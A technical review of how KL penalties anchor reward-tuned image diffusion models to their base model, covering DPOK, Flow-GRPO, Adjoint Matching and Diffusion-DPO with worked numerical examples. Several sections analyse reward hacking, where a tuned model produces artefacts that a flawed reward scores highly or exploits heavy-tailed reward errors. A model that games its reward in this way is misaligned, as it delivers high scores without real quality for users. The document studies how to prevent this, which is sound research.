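Artefacts become more common than plain images when their reward advantage of 3, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer they were in the base model. They were 9,000 times rarer, and ln 9000 is about 9.1, so this happens when β falls below about 0.33. Protection can fail abruptly as β falls. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds three percentage points of artefacts, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 48. A developer who saw few artefacts at 0.5 and reduced β to 0.2 for a little more reward would get almost nothing but artefacts.

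The penalty for leaving the base model has a ceiling. A model that makes only artefacts has a KL divergence from the base model of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 4.6 points of reward, more than the roughly 3 points that artefacts add. At β = 0.2, it is only 1.8 points.

Even if gloss were a real improvement, this penalty could make at most about a quarter of the images glossy, because lowering β further favours images with artefacts more than glossy ones.

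Real training may not reach this optimum. An artefact that appears once in 10,000 images would turn up in only about one in 400 groups of 24, so a short run might never find it, and its absence would be wrongly attributed to the penalty. GRPO also divides reward differences by each group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, the differences grow tenfold, which has the same effect on the update as cutting β to a tenth. The penalty is therefore effectively weaker when the images in a group get similar scores.

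### Are rewards more reliable near the base model?

One argument for the penalty is that a learned reward is reliable only on images like those it was trained on. *GARDO* applies this argument to image rewards, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes it as the main reason for the penalty in language-model tuning. If this is right, true quality should rise as the model begins to drift from the base model, then fall as it drifts further. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in language models in 2023. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their result as true reward rising at first, roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence, then falling beyond some point.

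The argument is only partly right for images. HPS did little better than chance at spotting artefacts in the test by Hong and colleagues, and untuned models also produce artefacts such as warped chairs and extra limbs. The reward therefore already scores some of the base model's images wrongly, and the penalty helps by keeping bad images rare. Closeness to the base model is also only a proxy for closeness to the reward's training images. PickScore was released in 2023 and FLUX.1-dev in 2024, so a model can stay very close to FLUX and still produce images unlike any that PickScore was trained on.

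Laidlaw and colleagues turn the argument into a guarantee, but with a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

For single images the reasoning is short. Measure reward and true quality in standard deviations over the base model's images, and let ρ be their correlation there. The reward then equals ρ times quality plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with quality on those images. Tuning can raise the average error by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

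$$\text{gain in quality}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the gain in reward exceeds the penalty, quality must have improved. The formula also sets the penalty's weight, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates as the reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A less trustworthy reward therefore needs a stronger penalty.

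Chi-squared penalises rare images much more heavily than KL does. In the invented example, a model that makes only artefacts has √χ² of about 100, against a KL divergence of 9.2, and its reward rises by about 19 standard deviations. The penalty outweighs that gain unless ρ is above 0.98. Both ρ and χ² are hard to calculate in practice, because ρ requires knowing the true quality and χ² requires the probability of a finished image. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a separate discriminator network. Fan and colleagues could not calculate even the KL divergence between finished images, so they penalised an upper bound summed over the denoising steps.

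KL offers no comparable guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. A model that receives a reward of 1,000 on one output in a thousand raises its average by 1 while behaving normally the rest of the time. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average reward this way with almost no increase in KL and no gain in true quality. In the solution above, Z is then infinite for every β, and no best model exists. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best model's true quality grows without limit as β falls.

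The language reward models tested appeared light-tailed. One test searched for token sequences that would fool the reward. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL and raised the reward by 0.026. Many image rewards, such as object counts and text accuracy, have a maximum, so the extreme case cannot arise for them. Having a maximum is only limited reassurance, because the rewards in the invented example never exceed 4 either.

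The benefit may also come from staying close to the base model rather than from the penalty itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an earlier result from language models in which an explicit KL penalty gave more training reward at a given distance from the base model, but no more true reward than stopping early.

### Skills that the reward does not measure

Fan and colleagues gave a different reason for the penalty, which is that a model tuned only on a reward may lose more of the original model's skill than it should. Rewards miss a lot, even when developers combine several. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model tuned on a preference score together with rewards for faithfulness and for respecting the prompt's constraints. An audit of 205 of its failures found two recurring kinds: unrequested garbled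 text, and cinematic photorealism in place of the requested style. The developers then added another reward aimed at those two failures. This approach works only after someone has noticed a failure, whereas a penalty for leaving the base model doesn't require anyone to identify failures first.

In the ratio formula, the exponential equals 1 when two images have the same reward, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference. Suppose that the reward depends only on the number of giraffes and that, among the base model's images with the right count, 19 are well drawn for each one that is smeared. The best model keeps this 19 to 1 ratio for every β above zero. Without the penalty, a model that draws only smeared giraffes is just as good as one that draws them well, provided the count is right. In principle, then, even a weak anchor is enough to preserve qualities that the reward ignores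 completely.

Few rewards are exactly equal for smeared and good images, though. If the detector scores smeared giraffes just 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.02 the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, and smeared giraffes outnumber good ones by eight to one.

The same arithmetic preserves the base model's faults. If the base model draws nine male surgeons for every female one and the reward does not depend on sex, the optimally tuned model keeps that ratio. The reward can also erode base properties that are worth keeping. If tuning brought the same shift towards White subjects that Abdel Magid and colleagues found with HPS and ImageReward, the penalty would slow the shift, but the reward would still favour it.

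A more serious drawback is that the penalty holds back good images that the base model rarely makes. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it treats a superb composition that the base model makes once in 10,000 tries exactly like an equally rare artefact. To become as common as an image that the base model makes 9,000 times more often, the composition needs a reward advantage of 9.1β.

*GARDO* demonstrates the problem with a small network trained on clusters of points, several of which have a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward when β was large, and collapsed onto only a few clusters when β was small. Adding a diversity bonus let the network find all the high-reward clusters, including the central one, which the base model generated least often.

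One alternative is to penalise how far an image has to move instead of how rare it was under the base model. *WTF?!* (2026) compares the exact optima under such a penalty and under KL, using a one-dimensional normal distribution as the base and a single bump as the reward. As the centre of the bump moved from 2 to 5 standard deviations from the base mean, the gap between the two solutions grew from 0.068 to 0.256. The choice of penalty therefore matters most when tuning aims at something the base model rarely produces. In image tuning, *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but that its own method, which has no KL penalty, did better on both reward and diversity.

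### Can the best model under the penalty itself lack diversity?

Researchers often rely on the KL penalty to keep outputs varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns language models, proves that the penalty prevents collapse in the sense that, if the reference gives every outcome some probability, so does the best tuned model. The proof is correct, but it allows those probabilities to be very small. In the invented example, plain images have a probability of only 0.3% at β = 0.2, so the model meets this condition without being diverse.

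GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the problem lies in the objective. They ask whether the best possible model, reached with unlimited computing power and perfect training, would give a high probability to all the high-reward outputs. Using the ratio formula, they identify two conditions under which it would not:

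- **Rewards differ and β is small.** If the reference makes two outputs equally often, a difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, an advantage of 0.1 makes one output e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits.
- **Rewards are equal but the reference strongly favours one output.** This is typical of rule-based rewards, which give full marks to every correct answer. The optimum keeps the reference's proportions, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. Changing β makes no difference.

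When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which output the tuned model favours. In one simulation, the rarer of two outputs had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, while the more common one had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. By the formula, the two outputs are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained model did switch from favouring one to favouring the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

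The argument is sound, but the paper's title is stronger than the mathematics supports. Under a strong penalty with modest differences in reward, the optimum can be nearly as varied as the base model. Equal rewards also preserve the base model's relative probabilities, so if the base model makes many kinds of correct image, the optimum does too.

The simplest experiment in the paper suggests that training itself adds to the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter language model for answering either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum should keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The objective alone cannot account for this unless the base model almost never answered 2.

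*Beyond the Dirac Delta* offers an explanation that also applies to images. In the gradient, the penalty turns each sampled image's reward into

$$r(x)-\beta\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every image, so there is no gain from generating any of them more often. An image that has become too rare has a higher value, which should make it more common again. But the correction, like the reward, acts only on images that the model still generates. In the same paper's runs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the penalty to GRPO recovered about 10% of the lost DreamSim distance when PickScore was the reward, and about 3% when HPSv2 was.

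GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum is varied. They pick a threshold for a good output and choose one good output z, ideally the one the reference makes most often. Every other output y above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The extra term exactly cancels the reference's preference, so all good outputs become equally likely. With this term, many runs in the test with 1s and 2s gave the two answers about equally often. On creative questions, the method raised the number of distinct answers from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.14, or to 4.62 with the penalty reversed. However, a measure of diversity in meaning did not improve.

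They did not test image models, where the method would probably face two difficulties. It needs the reference's probability for each finished image, which is not available. It also promotes rare, high-scoring outputs, which include the artefacts. In the invented example, with the threshold at 1.5, the method would raise the artefacts' share from 0.2% to 13% at β = 1. At β = 0.2 it would lower the share from 99% to 37%, because the artefacts' excess reward would no longer increase their share.

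*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes another approach, dividing an outcome's reward by how often the model produces it. The penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the model stays to the reference.

### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

The penalty above averages over the tuned model's images and goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(p_ref ‖ p), averages over the reference's images instead. A popular rule of thumb is that reverse KL settles on one peak of a distribution while forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the rule comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single Gaussian, to a distribution with several peaks. A large network can match all the peaks under either divergence, so what matters is the solution that each penalty defines. For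 forward KL it is

$$p(x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two images with equal rewards still keep the reference's proportions, so switching direction does not help a rare correct image. In other respects the two solutions can differ greatly, as the invented example shows:

| β | Plain, reverse KL | Artefacts, reverse KL | Plain, forward KL | Artefacts, forward KL |
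|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.2% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 83.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 6.0% | 93.2% |

Forward KL protects common images from disappearing, but it is poor at keeping rare artefacts out. It averages over the reference model's images, which almost never contain artefacts, so the model is penalised only for making fewer plain images. A stronger penalty compensates for this, and at β = 3 forward KL holds the artefacts to 0.4%. This is consistent with the view of GX-Chen and colleagues that the penalty's strength matters more than its direction, but a developer who switched direction and kept the same β could get a very different model.

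In the rabbit experiment, the penalty prevented lurid colours better in reinforcement learning than in supervised tuning. One reason could be that Fan and colleagues used reverse KL in the former and forward KL in the latter.

Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL penalties come mostly from language models. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward KL penalty amounts to training the model to imitate the reference's outputs as well as maximise reward. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the answers more varied than the task needed. That variety could be an advantage for an image generator that should give different pictures for different seeds.

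## How is the distance from the base model computed during reinforcement learning?

The ideal penalty compares the probability of each finished image under the tuned model and under the reference. For a language model this is easy, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. An image model can arrive at the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and the probability of the picture adds up all of them:

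$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Every factor is a simple Gaussian, but the integral covers all possible values of every intermediate image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each intermediate image is a code of 16,384 numbers, and each factor contains a neural network. The integral has no closed form, and estimating it for every training image would take too much computation.

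### A bound that adds up the steps

Fan and colleagues instead penalise the KL divergence between the tuned and base models over the whole path from noise to image. This divergence is at least as large as the one between the models' finished images, because the path includes the finished image and discarding information never increases a KL divergence.

The path divergence is also easy to calculate. The probability of a path is a product over steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per step. The starting noise adds nothing, because both models draw it from the same normal distribution. With the formula for two Gaussians of equal variance, this gives

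$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The average on the right runs over noisy images that the tuned model produces, which reinforcement learning generates anyway.

The bound can be loose because it also counts differences in how the two models reach the same image. Suppose a one-step model turns starting noise z into x_0 = sz + sε, where ε is fresh noise and s² = 1/2, and a tuned version produces −sz + sε instead. Both outputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the divergence between them is zero. For a given z, however, the means differ by 2sz, whose square averages 4s² = 2, and dividing by 2s² = 1 gives a path divergence of 2. The penalty therefore discourages changing which noise produces which image, even when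 the overall distribution of images stays the same.

### DPOK's algorithm

DPOK maximises α times the reward minus β times the sum above. For a single prompt, training goes as follows:

1. Generate ten images with the current model and keep all the intermediate noisy images.
2. Score the finished images with ImageReward.
3. Run the tuned and reference networks on the stored noisy images and compare their predictions.
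4. Update the weights to raise the reward and lower the penalty. Five updates use the same ten images, with clipped probability ratios to correct for the model having changed since it made them.
5. Repeat until the model has generated 20,000 images, which takes 10,000 updates.

For larger sets of prompts, Fan and colleagues also train a second network to predict the reward from a half-finished image, and subtract its prediction from the actual reward. This makes the gradient less noisy. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", it raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

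In the single-prompt runs, α was 10 and β was 0.01. Only their ratio affects which model is best, so one point of ImageReward offset 1,000 units of KL. The penalty can still be substantial because path divergences can be very large. For example, if the two means differ by a tenth of σ_t in each of 16,384 numbers over 50 steps, the divergence is 50 × 16,384 × 0.01/2 = 4,096, which is equivalent to about 4 points of ImageReward.

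#### The missing part of the gradient

A change in the weights affects the penalty in two ways. It changes how far apart the two networks' predictions are on a given noisy image, and it changes which noisy images the model produces. Writing KL_t for the divergence at step t, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}_t]+\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}_t\sum_{t'>t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t'-1}\mid x_{t'},c)\Big]$$

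Larger t means more noise, so the second term accounts for how each early step affects the divergence at later steps. DPOK drops this term to save computation, and Fan and colleagues found that the first term alone worked well. Flow-GRPO's loss also omits it.

This omission can let early steps drift further than they would under the full objective. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first denoising step leads to one of two kinds of half-finished image, A or B. From A, the base model always goes on to earn a reward of 1. From B, it earns 2 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best later steps raise B's success rate to 74%. That gives an average reward of 1.48 and a penalty of 0.83, so B is worth 0.65, less than A's 1. The full gradient would therefore push the first step towards A. DPOK's gradient leaves the later penalty out of the first step's update, so B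 counts as 1.48 and the update pushes towards B.

### Penalties on a fixed set of images

For reward-weighted supervised tuning, Fan and colleagues start from the forward divergence, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ). Apart from a constant, this is the average of −log p_θ(x_0) over the base model's images. Supervised tuning already minimises the same quantity with each image weighted by its reward r, so adding γ times the divergence changes the weight from r to r + γ. They call this regularisation KL-D, where D stands for data, and γ is the constant added to every reward in the rabbit experiment.

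If two images have rewards of 0.2 and 1.8, the second counts nine times as much as the first without the penalty. With γ = 2, the weights are 2.2 and 3.8, so the second counts only 1.7 times as much. The derivation requires positive weights, but ImageReward can be negative, so the code sets any negative weight to zero because training could otherwise fail.

KL-O, where O stands for output, keeps the original weights and adds a second target. Let f(x_t) be a network's prediction of the clean image. The loss at each step is

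$$\frac{r\,\|x_0-f_\theta(x_t)\|^2+\gamma\,\|f_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-f_\theta(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The first part pulls the prediction towards the actual training image and the second towards the base model's prediction.

Fan and colleagues present KL-O as a further upper bound, but their proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, where it does not hold in general. For three points spaced one unit apart on a line, the squared distance between the outer two is 4, but the squared distances between neighbours add up to only 2. The error matters little in practice because doubling the right-hand side makes the inequality true, and γ can absorb the factor of 2.

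If the base model is perfectly trained, the two penalties have the same average gradient. Such a model predicts the average of all clean images that could have produced x_t, so pulling towards many individual images has the same average effect as pulling towards that prediction. KL-O's gradient is less noisy, which may be one reason why it reduced over-saturation more than KL-D did.

Neither penalty applies to the noisy images that the tuned model itself produces, where errors can build up from step to step. If its half-finished images of rabbits are slightly greener than any in the fixed set, neither the fixed set nor the penalty has constrained what the network predicts from them at the next step.

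The choice between fixed and fresh images also determines the direction of the divergence. Each step's KL is the same in both directions for Gaussians of equal variance, but averaging it over the tuned model's paths bounds the reverse KL, while averaging it over the base model's paths bounds the forward KL.

Eight people compared images from a model tuned by reinforcement learning with the penalty and a model given supervised tuning with KL-O. They saw sets of four images, drawn from 160 per model across four prompts, and consistently preferred the reinforcement learning model on both prompt match and image quality. The two methods also learn from different images, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

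### The step penalty in a flow-matching model

A deterministic sampler cannot use this penalty. Each model moves a noisy image to one exact point, and if the two predictions differ at all, the points differ and the KL divergence is infinite. The noise that Flow-GRPO adds so that the model can try variations also makes the penalty finite. Its sampler takes the step

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

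Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and a sets the noise level. Since x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1 and v estimates x_1 − x_0, x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the pure noise x_1. The sampler replaces part of this estimated noise with fresh noise.

To get the penalty, compare the means of this step for two different velocities. Their difference is (1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t))Δt times the difference in velocity. With the schedule above, the first factor becomes 1 + a²/2, which does not depend on t. Squaring the difference and dividing by twice the step's variance, 2σ_t²Δt, gives

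$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac a2+\frac1a\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}\;\|v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

A given difference in velocity moves the mean by the same amount at every step, but the resulting KL divergence grows towards the end because the sampler adds less noise at each step.

This pattern depends on the noise schedule. VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), part of a ByteDance library for tuning image models by reinforcement learning, includes Flow-GRPO's sampler and DanceGRPO's, which uses the same σ at every step. The table gives the coefficient of the squared velocity difference for Δt = 0.1.

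| Time t | Fresh noise, Flow-GRPO (a = 0.7) | KL factor, Flow-GRPO | KL factor, constant σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mostly noise) | 0.66 | 0.018 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 (nearly finished) | 0.07 | 1.42 | 1.05 |

Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the same velocity difference is penalised 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. With constant noise, the ratio is about 10. If the velocity difference stayed the same through ten equal steps of Flow-GRPO, the last step would account for nearly half of the total penalty. Real samplers often use unequal steps, which changes these figures because the penalty at each step is proportional to Δt.

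The difference is even greater for equal changes to the predicted image. The network's prediction of the finished image is x_t − t·v, so a given change in that prediction needs a velocity change nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Squaring the velocity change gives a factor of 81, on top of the 81-fold difference for equal velocity changes, so the penalty is 81 × 81 = 6,561 times as large.

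The model settles the layout early and the fine detail late. The standard penalty weights the late steps more heavily, so it constrains texture much more than composition. This might help explain why the penalty preserved so little variety in the experiments in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. Some alternatives weight the steps differently.

The penalty also depends on the noise level a. For a given velocity difference and β, halving a from 0.7 to 0.35 makes the penalty 2.9 times as large, and the penalty is smallest at a = √2. That value also removes a bias described below.

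At t = 1 the schedule's noise level σ is infinite. VeRL-Omni avoids this by using the next timestep in the denominator. With ten equal steps and a = 0.7, the first step then has σ = 2.2 and a KL factor of 0.010.

### Does the code sum or average?

The formula sums the squared differences over all the numbers in the image's latent representation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses 65,536 numbers for a 512 by 512 pixel image, so averaging the squared differences instead of summing them gives a value 65,536 times smaller.

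VeRL-Omni's sampler averages the log-probability of a step over these numbers, and the formula in VeRL-Omni's *GRPO-Guard* does the same for the squared difference between two models' means. That formula compares the tuned model with the recent version that generated the images, but the divergence from the base model has the same form.

If the code averages both the penalty and the log-probability used in the policy gradient, the balance between them stays the same, because the penalty and the pull towards reward both become 65,536 times smaller. If it sums the log-probability but averages the penalty, the penalty's effective weight is β divided by 65,536. Someone copying a β from one codebase to another therefore has to check how each codebase computes both terms.

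The step size is also easy to leave out, because the standard deviation that VeRL-Omni's Flow-GRPO sampler returns is σ_t, without the factor √Δt. Dividing by 2σ_t² instead of 2σ_t²Δt would make the penalty ten times too small at Δt = 0.1 and would make its strength depend on the number of steps.

### The bias from the starting noise

Even with the right formula and perfect training, the path penalty can lead to the wrong model. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, traced the problem to the starting noise, which tuning cannot change. The ideal solution multiplies each image's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales once over all images. The path penalty instead leads to a separate rescaling for each starting noise x_1:

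$$p^*(x_0\mid x_1)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid x_1)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_1)}$$

Suppose a base model makes only vivid and plain images. Half of all starting noises give a vivid image 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, so half of its images are vivid. Suppose also that exp(r/β) is three times as large for vivid images as for plain ones. In the ideal solution, 75% of images are vivid. Under the path penalty, the share of vivid images rises to 25% for the first group of noises and 96% for the second, for an average of 61%. The average is below 75% because the model cannot draw the second group of noises more often, even though that group gives more vivid images.

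This problem gets worse the more the starting noise determines the image. In the limit of a deterministic sampler, each starting noise can lead to only one image, and the optimal tuned model is the base model.

#### Removing the influence of the starting noise

The bias disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. Every starting noise then leads to the same distribution of images, so Z(x_1) is constant and training recovers the ideal solution. The DPOK bound also becomes tight at the optimum, because both models then have the same distribution of paths to any given image.

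Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. Their schedule for the straight-line flows in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX is σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t), which is Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2. The standard random sampler for diffusion models, which Fan and colleagues use in their derivation, is also memoryless in the limit of many small steps.

Flow-GRPO usually uses a = 0.7. Under the condition in *Adjoint Matching*, any a above zero would suffice with infinitely many steps, because σ_t grows without limit near t = 1. With ten steps and a cap on the first, however, the starting noise keeps some influence. In the simplest case, a model with only one possible image, the continuous-time correlation between the noise at t = 0.9 and the noise at t = 0.5 is 0.58 when a = 0.7, but only 0.11 when a = √2. Much of the layout takes shape in this range, so the bias could matter in practice.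 Raising a makes each step noisier, which probably means the sampler needs more steps to give clean images.

A second reason to prefer √2 is that the tuned model then follows the ideal solution with any sampler. This matters because people usually tune with a random sampler and then generate images with a deterministic one. For the base model, both samplers give the same distribution of images, because its velocity has a fixed mathematical relation to the probabilities of the noisy images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only their memoryless schedule preserves this relation during tuning. In a one-dimensional test, tuning gave the right distribution with this schedule but not with constant noise.

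#### Training by matching a target

*Adjoint Matching* is also the name of their training method, which needs a reward with a usable gradient. It has three stages:

1. Generate images with the tuned model and the memoryless schedule.
2. Calculate how each finished image should change to raise r/β. Carry this gradient back through the denoising steps, using the base model's network, to get a direction g_t for every noisy image on the path.
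3. Train the tuned network to match the target

$$v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,g_t$$

The minus sign appears because the velocity points towards noise. The target is the base model's own prediction plus a correction, so there is no separate penalty to add. Doubling β halves the correction on a given path.

Ordinary backpropagation would instead carry the gradient through the tuned model and add terms for how the penalty changes along the way. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum, and so omit them. Before training reaches the optimum, g_t is not the true gradient, but training can still settle only at the optimal model. They report that the method improved realism, match with the prompt and scores from reward models not used in training, while keeping good diversity.

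A follow-up, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), derives a matching loss for other noise schedules. This gives developers a wider choice of samplers, but a schedule that is not memoryless brings back the starting-noise bias.

### What the penalty costs

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. With a ten-step sampler, generating an image takes 10 forward passes, and training on all ten steps takes the equivalent of 30. Running the reference network at each step adds 10 more, increasing the total by 25%. This estimate leaves out the reward model and assumes one update per image. The reference network's predictions stay the same across updates on the same images, so a developer making several updates can calculate them once and store them. For 24 images and ten steps, they take up about 31 megabytes at two bytes per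 number.

Keeping a separate copy of the base model's weights takes much more memory than using low-rank adapters, which make the copy unnecessary. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has about 2.5 billion parameters, so a second copy needs about 5 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. However, some software always sets up a reference worker alongside the model in training, as VeRL-Omni's trainer does according to its *Trainer Interface* (2026).

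Adjoint Matching needs more computation per image because it also runs a backward pass through the base model at every step. It can run these passes one at a time, so it uses far less memory than backpropagation through the entire sampler.

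## How does the base model act as an anchor when training on preference pairs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but its training loop computes neither a reward nor a penalty. The base model instead acts through the loss, which compares the preferred image in each pair (the winner) with the rejected one (the loser).

### From a penalty to a loss on pairs

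The best model under the KL penalty gives each image the reference's probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p_\beta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

Read this way, a tuned model is the optimal model for some reward, and the formula recovers that reward up to a constant. DPO looks for the model whose implied reward best explains people's choices. Under the usual preference model, people prefer the winner with probability sigmoid(r(x^w) − r(x^l)). Both images share a prompt, so log Z cancels, and the loss for one pair is

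$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)}\right)$$

Suppose the tuned model is twice as likely as the reference to generate the winner and half as likely to generate the loser. With β = 1, this corresponds to a predicted 80% chance that people prefer the winner. With β = 0.1, the predicted chance is 53%, and raising it to 80% would require the winner-to-loser probability ratio to be about a million times the reference's, instead of four times. Fitting the same preferences therefore requires much less drift from the reference when β is large, which is why *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) describes β as controlling how strictly the reference anchors training.

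### Replacing probabilities with denoising errors

Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image, so the diffusion version of the method, Diffusion-DPO, works with denoising steps. It also avoids generating anything. It takes the two finished images, adds noise to them, and checks how well each network removes it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show how the log-ratio for one step turns into a comparison of errors. If μ_q is the mean of the correct denoising step, given the finished image, then the average log-ratio is

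$$\frac{\|\mu_q-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|\mu_q-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

It is positive when the tuned model's step lies closer to the correct one than the reference's step does. Each mean depends on the predicted noise, so the same comparison works on noise predictions. For the winner, write the change in error relative to the reference as

$$\Delta^w=\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2-\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2$$

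where ε is the noise actually added, and define Δ^l in the same way for the loser. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(\Delta^l-\Delta^w)\big)$$

The difference Δ^l − Δ^w is the margin. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a pair of images with their prompt, and one random noise level t.
2. Add the same noise to both images.
3. Have the tuned network and the reference each predict the noise in both, which takes four predictions.
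4. Compute the margin and update the tuned network to widen it.

This procedure takes two shortcuts. It creates the noisy images by adding noise to the finished picture, although the derivation requires the intermediate images the tuned model would have produced while generating it. It also uses a single random step instead of the whole path, which replaces the intended loss with an upper bound.

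*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss for flow-matching models, with predicted velocities in place of predicted noise. The derivation gives each noise level its own weight, which is the same as the factor in Flow-GRPO's KL penalty apart from the step size. Implementations keep this weight constant, so DPO doesn't emphasise late steps as heavily as Flow-GRPO's penalty does.

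### The reference as a baseline

The reference network is frozen, so its errors are constants as far as the gradient is concerned. Writing m for the margin and e for the tuned network's squared errors, Li and colleagues' gradient formula amounts to

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(-\beta m)\;\nabla_\theta\big(e^w-e^l\big)$$

Each update lowers the error on the winner and raises it on the loser. The reference affects only the factor that scales the update, which starts at β/2 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning pulls the model back when it has moved too far, whereas DPO only makes further updates smaller.

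Training on a single pair never quite stops widening the margin, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. A wider margin can raise the loss only when people disagree about the pair. If three quarters of people prefer image A to image B and the dataset reflects this, the loss is lowest when β times the margin equals ln 3, or about 1.1, and rises beyond that. When each pair has only one recorded choice, no single pair has such a minimum, and drift from the base model is limited by the shrinking gradient, the learning rate, conflicting pairs elsewhere in the data and the decision to stop training.

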